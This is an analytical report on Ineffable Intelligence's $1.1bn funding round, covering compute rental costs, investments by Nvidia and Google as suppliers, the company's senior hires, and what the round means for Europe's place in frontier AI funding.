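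The first machines may well have been outside Europe. ServerNews' *Google Cloud и NVIDIA запустят в ноябре инстансы на базе Vera Rubin* (2026) reported in October that A5X would become generally available in Europe in November, while Компьютерное Обозрение expected the European launch to follow the first one. Google could have given an early customer machines in Europe before then, but neither company has said it did.

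### What half the round would buy

If Ineffable spends half of the $1.1bn on computing, the number of chips it can rent for a year is:

chips = $550m ÷ (price per chip-hour × 8,760 hours)

At $3 an hour, this comes to about 21,000 chips, but $3 is roughly the price of an H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) also gives a median advertised price of $3.53 in mid-October. Newer chips cost far more to rent. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives late November prices for two chips from Blackwell, the generation on which Ineffable started its work with Nvidia.

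| Chip | Price per hour | Chip-hours for $550m | Chips for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, actual rentals | $2.74 | 201m | 22,900 |
| Any chip at $3 | $3.00 | 183m | 20,900 |
| B200 | $9.52 | 58m | 6,600 |
| B300 | $10.85 | 51m | 5,800 |

The B200 and B300 figures are market estimates, and a customer that rents thousands of chips for a year normally gets a discount. With 30% off the B200 price, Ineffable could afford about 9,400 B200s. Rubin chips have no comparable public price yet, and will probably cost more per hour and do more work. Some of the rented hours would also be lost to hardware failures. Amin Vahdat, who runs Google's AI infrastructure, says that in a system of 100,000 chips something is always broken, and one failure can send a whole training run back to its last saved point.

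Rental prices for Nvidia chips have been rising. 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, citing the data company Silicon Data, reports that renting a B200 without a long contract cost 28% more in November than in May, so the same money bought 22% fewer hours. Prices for two-year contracts rose by only 14%. If Ineffable fixed its price in June, it avoided much of this increase. Scott (2026) reports in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* that Nebius, another cloud company, raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% from 1 October.

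These prices also limit the size of Ineffable's cluster. According to Nvidia, Google can connect up to 80,000 Rubin GPUs at a single site. Renting that many at the B300 price would use up the $1.1bn in 53 days. "One of the largest clusters" must therefore mean one much smaller than the maximum, at least until Ineffable raises more money. The description was also easier to meet in June, because nobody had A5X machines running yet.

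*谷歌AI基建主管谈*, 张's account of an interview with Vahdat, puts Google's expected capital spending for 2026 at more than $200bn, most of it on data centres. At that rate, about $550m a day, Google would spend the equivalent of Ineffable's $1.1bn round in two days.

The comparison is a little unfair, because Google's money also pays for equipment that serves search, video and cloud customers, including Ineffable, and that lasts for years. But even spread over six years, Google's $200bn would be $33bn a year, and Ineffable's $550m would be less than 2% of that. If the superlearner needs as much computing as today's leading language models, $1.1bn will cover only part of the cost. Silver would then need either algorithms that learn much more from each hour of computing or early results good enough to bring in more money.

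### Suppliers that are also shareholders

Two of Ineffable's shareholders, Nvidia and Google, also stand to earn money from its spending on computing. Google rents Ineffable the machines, which contain chips that Google buys from Nvidia.

Critics argue that such arrangements let a supplier turn its own cash into sales. Suppose Nvidia pays $100m for shares in a startup, which spends the whole amount on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia gets its cash back and reports $100m of revenue, but in effect it has swapped chips for shares. Its sales look the same as if the customer had used its own money, and other companies may build data centres to meet demand that depends on Nvidia's investments. In the late 1990s, telephone equipment makers such as Lucent lent customers the money to buy their products, and lost heavily when those customers failed.

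Defenders of the arrangement point out that chips are scarce and that even a lab with money may have to wait for them. A supplier that owns part of the lab has a reason to fill the lab's orders sooner and to help its engineers. The startup needs the chips whoever provides the money, so its demand is real.

Ineffable's funding is at most partly circular. If it spent $550m on Google's machines and half of that eventually reached Nvidia, Nvidia would receive $275m. If Nvidia invested the reported $250m, it supplied about 23% of the round, so only about $62m of those sales would be its own money coming back. The other $213m would come from Sequoia, the British state and the other investors. Nvidia's annual sales are hundreds of billions of dollars, so neither amount would make much difference to them. The worry about circular funding makes more sense for Nvidia's investments as a group, since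 Leonis found that Nvidia holds stakes in 34 neolabs.

The benefit to Ineffable is easier to show. It had Vera Rubin machines in July, about four months before Google planned to offer them to customers generally. Its shareholders may have helped it get them early, but so may Silver's reputation and the chance to test new hardware on an unusual workload. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reported similar access for another new AI lab in the same month. Nvidia is reportedly a shareholder there too, so the two cases don't show whether a lab without Nvidia's money would have had to wait.

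The claim that shared ownership aligns the companies' interests is weaker. A $250m investment would have bought Nvidia 4.9% of Ineffable. If a supplier with a stake that size charges Ineffable an extra $10m, it gains $10m in sales and loses roughly $0.5m through its shares. It wants Ineffable to survive but still benefits from charging a high price.

Google's position is more awkward because its own laboratory, DeepMind, competes with Ineffable, which will be running its most valuable software on Google's computers. Technology that hides a customer's data from the owner of the machines is becoming available, but the example Google and Nvidia gave in October was the A4X Max, an older machine than the A5X.

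No public evidence shows that either investment obliged Ineffable to buy anything. The company says it chose Google after "a rigorous evaluation of the infrastructure market". That may be true, but the announcement mentions the seed round twice without disclosing that Google had invested in it. Silver also had a familiar alternative to Nvidia's chips, since AlphaZero ran on chips Google designed. Renting Nvidia's chips from Google brings business to both shareholders. There are good technical reasons to do it, but without the contracts outsiders can't tell how much the shareholdings mattered.

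### The six "cofounders"

The senior hires that Ineffable confirmed in September fit a company that expects to run very large RL experiments.

| Name | Job at Ineffable | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Junhyuk Oh | Leads reinforcement learning | Led RL on AlphaStar at DeepMind, and later worked on DiscoRL |
| Wojciech Czarnecki | Leads the science team | Studied how groups of AI agents compete and cooperate at DeepMind |
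| Lasse Espeholt | Computing, infrastructure and engineering strategy | Worked on Google's MetNet weather models |
| Chris Apps | "Mission acceleration" | Managed large research projects at DeepMind, after jobs at Barclays and Deloitte |
| Alexandre Laterre | Research engineering | Head of research at InstaDeep, a London AI company that BioNTech bought in 2023 |
| Heather Gorham | Computing, fundraising and operations | Partner at Flying Fish |

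Kahn mentions only weather forecasting from Espeholt's earlier work, but IMPALA is closer to Espeholt's new job. Espeholt was the first author of DeepMind's 2018 paper on IMPALA, a system in which many machines generate experience while others learn from it. The system also corrects for experience from an outdated policy, a problem that grows with the number of machines.

In the same year, Laterre was the first author of a paper on "ranked reward", a method that brings some of the benefits of self-play to problems without an opponent. The system earns a reward for beating most of its own recent scores, so the standard rises as it improves. Ineffable will need a similar method if it wants a system to teach itself science, which has no opponent either.

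Czarnecki also worked on agents that learned to play capture the flag in teams in the video game Quake III Arena, one of the better-known examples of RL agents learning to collaborate. Silver has said that the agents in Ineffable's simulations will also collaborate.

Czarnecki, Oh and Apps all worked with Silver on AlphaStar. Constantin (2026), in *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it*, argues that Silver is rebuilding that team, from the years before DeepMind reorganised around Gemini. This overstates the case a little, since AlphaStar's 2019 paper had about 40 authors and only four of them, counting Silver, are among Ineffable's seven named leaders. AlphaStar is also a slightly odd model for a company that wants to do without human data, because it started by learning from human games.

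Some of the six arrived before September. Gorham had joined by April, and Nvidia was already calling Espeholt a cofounder on 21 July. Kahn credits Gorham with helping to secure the Google agreement.

The size of the rest of the staff is uncertain. Distill Intelligence's *Latest Ineffable Intelligence News & Updates*, a commercial company profile, gives a range of 10 to 50 employees, probably from around June. If Ineffable had 50 people and each cost $1m a year in cash, the half of the round not spent on computing would pay them for 11 years. The company could hire several times as many people, or spend well over half of the money on chips.

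## Whether the round strengthens Europe's place in frontier AI

Much of what Ineffable spends on chips will go to American companies, but most of the people it hires will probably work in London. Optimists about the round tend to emphasise the people, while sceptics tend to point to the chips and the investors.

### The optimists' case

A researcher whom investors were competing to fund started his company in London and stayed there. In February Ashish Patel of Houlihan Lokey, an investment bank that earns fees when companies raise money, told Dharampal-Hornby that this was further evidence that Europe "can produce globally significant companies". Ineffable had produced nothing by then, so it was evidence only that Europe can attract a great deal of money for one person.

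The better argument is that Ineffable plans to do without human text, so the text and pre-trained models its rivals have accumulated should give them no head start. A European company that copies American language models starts behind in training data, customers and experience. With Ineffable's method, Europe's main handicap would be money, which fits the view in Prosus' *State of AI in Europe* (2026) that the continent has enough ideas and talent but is short of capital and slowed by regulation.

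But a new method doesn't remove the American lead in computing power, which matters even more to a system that has to generate its own experience. Ineffable also couldn't easily keep the method to itself. Silver's former colleagues at DeepMind know most of what he knew when he left, and they could return to his approach with far more chips as soon as it looked promising.

### Where DeepMind's researchers are going

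Optimists also hope that people leaving DeepMind will start more companies in Europe. Some have, including Arthur Mensch, who cofounded Mistral, and the founders of Emulate.

Most of the recent DeepMind leavers whose destinations are known joined American companies instead. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks technical staff. Anthropic hired a quarter of the researchers and advanced engineers who had left DeepMind over the previous year, Meta hired 21% and OpenAI 14%. Some may have stayed in London, where all three companies have offices.

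In 2022–23 DeepMind made 49% of all hires for such jobs in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. By 2025–26 its share had fallen to 18.6%. The drop is mostly bad news for DeepMind rather than for European AI. The laboratory was still hiring about two people worldwide for every one who left, down from 12 in 2023. Its share fell because others were hiring faster, and Zeki names Mistral and Anthropic as the main winners in the region. More competition for researchers in Europe should benefit the researchers, and perhaps Europe too.

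Zeki's data covers 20,900 people at ten companies and relies on public information, so it probably misses many moves to small startups. Nolan's interviews are more useful for understanding why people leave. Current and former staff told him that DeepMind had reorganised around Gemini, leaving less room for open-ended research, and that rivals were offering large sums of cash or shares that might soon be very valuable. DeepMind had also made it harder to publish, with a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers.

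On 5 August, Demis Hassabis gave up the chief executive's job at Google DeepMind to become chairman, and moments later Jeff Dean and several other senior researchers announced that they were leaving, according to Fortune's *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (2026). Dean's group founded Discovery Loop, an American company. Ioannis Antonoglou, who worked with Silver on AlphaGo, had left in 2024 to cofound Reflection AI, which is also American. DeepMind's alumni do start new companies, but only some of those companies are European.

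Silver may have recruited Wojciech Czarnecki from another startup, Fundamental, rather than directly from DeepMind. In late August Nolan described Czarnecki as Fundamental's chief technology officer, and less than two weeks later Kahn reported that he was at Ineffable.

### Four meanings of "European"

People who disagree about whether Ineffable is a European success often mean different things by "European". They may mean where a company's people work, who owns its shares, whose computers it runs on, or who controls it and which country's law governs it.

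| | Location | Ownership | Infrastructure | Legal control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ineffable | London | Probably Silver for the most part; new investors, many of them American, bought 21.6% in April | Google's cloud and Nvidia's chips | British company; Silver probably has most of the votes |
| Mistral | Paris | Founders, with European and American investors | Building its own data centres in Europe, with Nvidia's chips | French and EU law |
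| AMI Labs | Paris | Founders, with investors including Nvidia, Samsung and Toyota's venture arm | Not public | Probably French and EU law |
| Google DeepMind | London, with laboratories elsewhere | Alphabet | Google's own data centres and chips | British subsidiary whose American parent has the final say |

DeepMind is European only in location, yet it has probably done more for AI research in Europe than any company that passes all four tests. Researchers train others, spend their salaries and pay most of their taxes where they work, though ownership matters more once a company makes a profit.

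Both of Ineffable's lead investors are American, as sceptics point out, but Silver appears to have kept between 59% and 78% of the company. His stake could shrink fairly quickly. If the company sold a fifth of itself in each of three more rounds, he would own between 30% and 40%, and he could lose his voting majority unless his shares carried extra votes.

American money also benefits Europe because Americans bear most of the loss if the research fails. London would still have had the laboratory for a few years, and its staff would have learned a good deal.

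Infrastructure is Ineffable's weakest point. American cloud companies have to obey American courts and export rules wherever their machines are, so a decision in Washington could interrupt the British laboratory's work. Mistral is less exposed because it is building its own data centres, but it still needs Nvidia's chips. No one can be completely independent, since even Nvidia relies on factories in Taiwan that use Dutch machines.

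Britain is also outside the EU, so a British success adds to Europe's totals without necessarily making the EU more independent. Mistral and AMI work under the EU's AI Act at home, whereas Ineffable will mainly have to deal with it if it offers a system to users in the EU. British companies can't assume that they qualify for EU money.

### How much one round moves the totals

Tech.eu's *AI: Europe’s 10 most-funded companies in H1 2026* (2026) found that Britain, France and Germany dominated European AI funding in the first half of the year, and that large investments drove the total. According to Tech.eu's database (2026), European AI companies raised €6.0bn in 156 rounds, including loans. The ten largest rounds came to about €4.9bn, or 81% of the total, and Ineffable and AMI accounted for 30% of the total.

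Other databases give far higher totals. HumanX's *European AI Startups Grab Record 55% of VC Capital* (2026), which uses Crunchbase's data, puts the total for the same six months at $23bn, with 73% going to 38 companies. The totals seem to differ mainly because the databases define AI companies differently. Crunchbase includes the driverless-car company Wayve and the drug designer Isomorphic Labs, while Tech.eu files Isomorphic under healthcare.

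AI's share of European venture money varies just as much. Rothschild & Co (2026) puts it at 22% of the larger rounds in the first half, while *Sequoia's London Exit Not a Sign US Investors Are Souring on Europe* (Krudy, 2026) quotes PitchBook data that put it at 68% of all venture investment so far this year. For the United States, the same two sources give 77% and 83%. A claim that Europe is catching up or falling behind in AI's share of investment therefore needs to state whose definition it uses.

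Ineffable's effect on the totals also depends on which count is used. The table's narrow count comes from Tech.eu and its broad count from Crunchbase. The figure for all European venture capital comes from KPMG (2026), which names Ineffable among the British deals that increased it.

| Total in 2026 | Amount | Ineffable's share |
|---|---|---|
| British AI, to 18 November, narrow count | €4.7bn | 20% |
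| British AI, first half, broad count | $12bn | 9% |
| All British startups, second quarter | €11bn | 9% |
| European AI, first half, narrow count | €6.0bn | 16% |
| European AI, first half, broad count | $23bn | 5% |
| All European venture capital, second quarter | $25.6bn | 4% |

Tech.eu (2026) reports that the British quarterly figure, which includes loans, was 174% higher than a year earlier. Without Ineffable's round the increase would have been about 150%, so most of the growth came from other funding. The round matters much more within European AI, where it supplied more than three-quarters of the money companies raised in April on the narrow count.

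One deal can even change which country is ahead. Britain led in the first half, but by mid-November France's total was €4.8bn and Britain's was €4.7bn, according to Tech.eu, because Mistral had raised €3.0bn in September. The totals appear to include loans, and €723m of France's is money Mistral borrowed in March. Britain was probably still ahead if only share sales are counted.

### The American comparison

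American companies in all sectors raised $412.7bn in the first half of 2026, more than in any previous full year (Axios, 2026). KPMG's two quarterly figures for Europe add up to $51.6bn, an eighth as much. *State of European Tech*, an annual report by the venture firm Atomico, found that American startups raised 3.4 times as much as European ones in 2017 and 7.4 times as much in the first nine months of 2026 (cited in Saillofest, 2026). Europe was still on course to raise $81bn for the year, its second-highest total.

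The funding gap between North America and Europe is wider in AI. PYMNTS's *AI Startups Raised $221 Billion in Q1* (2026) cites a Crunchbase figure for North America that is almost ten times what Crunchbase counted for Europe over a period twice as long.

Two companies account for much of the gap between American and European startup funding. KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q2 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI raised $122bn in the first quarter and Anthropic raised $65bn in the second. Without them, American startups would have raised 4.4 times as much as European ones instead of eight times. An ordinary European software company therefore faces a smaller disadvantage than the eightfold gap suggests. But a frontier laboratory has to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI raised 111 times as much as Ineffable. Google, which doesn't depend on venture capital, plans to spend more than $122bn on equipment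 this year.

American investors also supply much of the venture capital in Europe. Krudy reports that American firms provided 70% of the $58.7bn that had gone into European startups by November. The true share may be lower, because PitchBook often counts the whole value of any round in which an American firm took part. Dealroom and Prosus' *State of AI in Europe* (2026) estimates that over half the capital for late-stage AI companies comes from foreign investors, mostly American. Neither figure shows how many large rounds had an American lead investor, as Ineffable's did.

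European firms would struggle to lead such rounds because their funds are too small. Dina (2026), in *Revolut backer Balderton reportedly raising $1.5B for two new funds*, notes that the $1.3bn Balderton raised in 2024 was the most a European venture firm had raised at the time. That money was split between two funds and meant for many companies, yet all of it would barely have covered Ineffable's seed round. Balderton now wants to raise $500m for its next early-stage fund, and a $250m cheque to one company would use half of that.

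Sequoia, Ineffable's lead investor, no longer thinks it needs to be in Europe. It closed its London office in November after about six years (Dina, 2026, *‘We simply don’t see the need’*). The closure probably makes little difference to Ineffable, because Alfred Lin and Sonya Huang ran the deal from San Francisco, according to *红杉资本关闭伦敦办公室撤离欧洲* (凤凰网财经, 2026), a Chinese account of Bloomberg's report. Krudy argues that American investors are still very keen on Europe, and their investment supports this. That investment also means that more of the decisions about European companies will be made in California.

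### Where European models stand

The strongest public models in late 2026 come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best models with downloadable weights are Chinese. Europe's contribution to the leading models is mostly DeepMind's work on Gemini, which is European only by location.

Mistral is the main European alternative. The Next Web reported in October that Mistral had released the weights of Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Parameter count measures size, not ability. The release matters to European governments and banks because they can run the model on their own machines without sending data to an American company. Mistral also has customers and revenue.

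Mistral's September round was more than three times the size of Ineffable's, and Tech.eu's *Mistral AI closes €3B round* (2026) puts it at 80.9% of all European AI funding over 30 days. OpenAI's raise was still about 35 times as large as Mistral's. Mistral gives Europe a usable supplier now, while Ineffable offers a small chance of something better than any current model. Mistral is worth more to Europe in the next few years because Europe is worried about being cut off.

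### What the Scaleup Europe Fund is meant to change

The EU is addressing the shortage of large European investors through the Scaleup Europe Fund, which started investing in 2026. *Pigment raises $250M at $2.3B valuation in round led by EQT fund* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the fund's aim as keeping fast-growing European technology companies from raising money abroad. The European Commission and private investors such as the insurer Allianz back the fund. The Swedish firm EQT, whose venture arm invested in Ineffable, manages it and hopes to raise €5bn.

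In October the fund led a $250m round for Pigment, a Paris company that sells business planning software. Most of the other investors were American, and Nvidia planned to join them. The fund therefore seems more likely to change who leads large rounds than to replace American money.

The €5bn fund would probably not have helped Silver in April. It is meant for companies already growing fast, and it is unclear whether a British company could qualify. Pigment, with more than $100m in annual recurring revenue, is also a much safer investment than a laboratory with no product. A round the size of Ineffable's would take nearly a fifth of the fund, and one the size of Mistral's latest would take three-fifths. The fund could lead several rounds of a few hundred million euros, but it couldn't finance a European company on OpenAI's scale.

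A German programme comes closer to what Ineffable does: SPRIND, the federal agency for breakthrough innovation, is running a contest for new AI laboratories. According to SPRIND's *Next Frontier AI Teams*, the agency will help three winners raise up to €1bn each from public and private investors in autumn 2028. Silver raised nearly that much two and a half years earlier, mostly from private investors.

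Prosus sees pension funds, which hold €13tn in Europe, as the bigger source of money. It says that raising the share they put into venture capital to 3% would immediately release €100bn. That figure is hard to reconcile with the total, because 3% of €13tn is €390bn, so the funds would already need to have about €290bn in venture capital. Even a much smaller increase would far exceed the Scaleup Europe Fund, but pension managers would have to accept losing money on most of the companies they backed.

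### How to tell whether Europe has gained

Published research would be the earliest sign that the round is strengthening Europe's place in frontier AI. If Ineffable explains how its systems learn, universities and startups across Europe can use the work, whoever owns the company. This would be especially valuable now that DeepMind publishes less. But Ineffable also has commercial reasons for secrecy. American laboratories can read anything it does publish, so the benefit to Europe would depend on whether European groups build on the research.

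Ineffable's staff numbers could overstate its contribution to European AI, because hiring a researcher from DeepMind's London office adds nobody to the region, at least at first. Europe would gain more if Ineffable brought people back from California, or if employees who left after a few years started companies in Europe. It would be a bad sign if an American office grew while the London one shrank, even if the headquarters never moved.

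The round's value to Europe also depends on where the profits go when investors sell. Balderton put £1m into the first round of Revolut, a London finance company, and has reportedly sold about $2bn of its stake. Some of that money can go back into European startups. If Ineffable were sold successfully, much of the investors' profit would go to America, although Silver's share would go to charity.

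Listing in New York wouldn't necessarily be a loss for Britain, since Arm listed there in 2023 and kept its headquarters in Cambridge. A sale to an American company would be riskier, because the buyer could close the laboratory or make it work on the buyer's own products, and the British state's stake is too small to prevent that. If the buyer were Google, Silver and several of his colleagues would be back at the company they had left.
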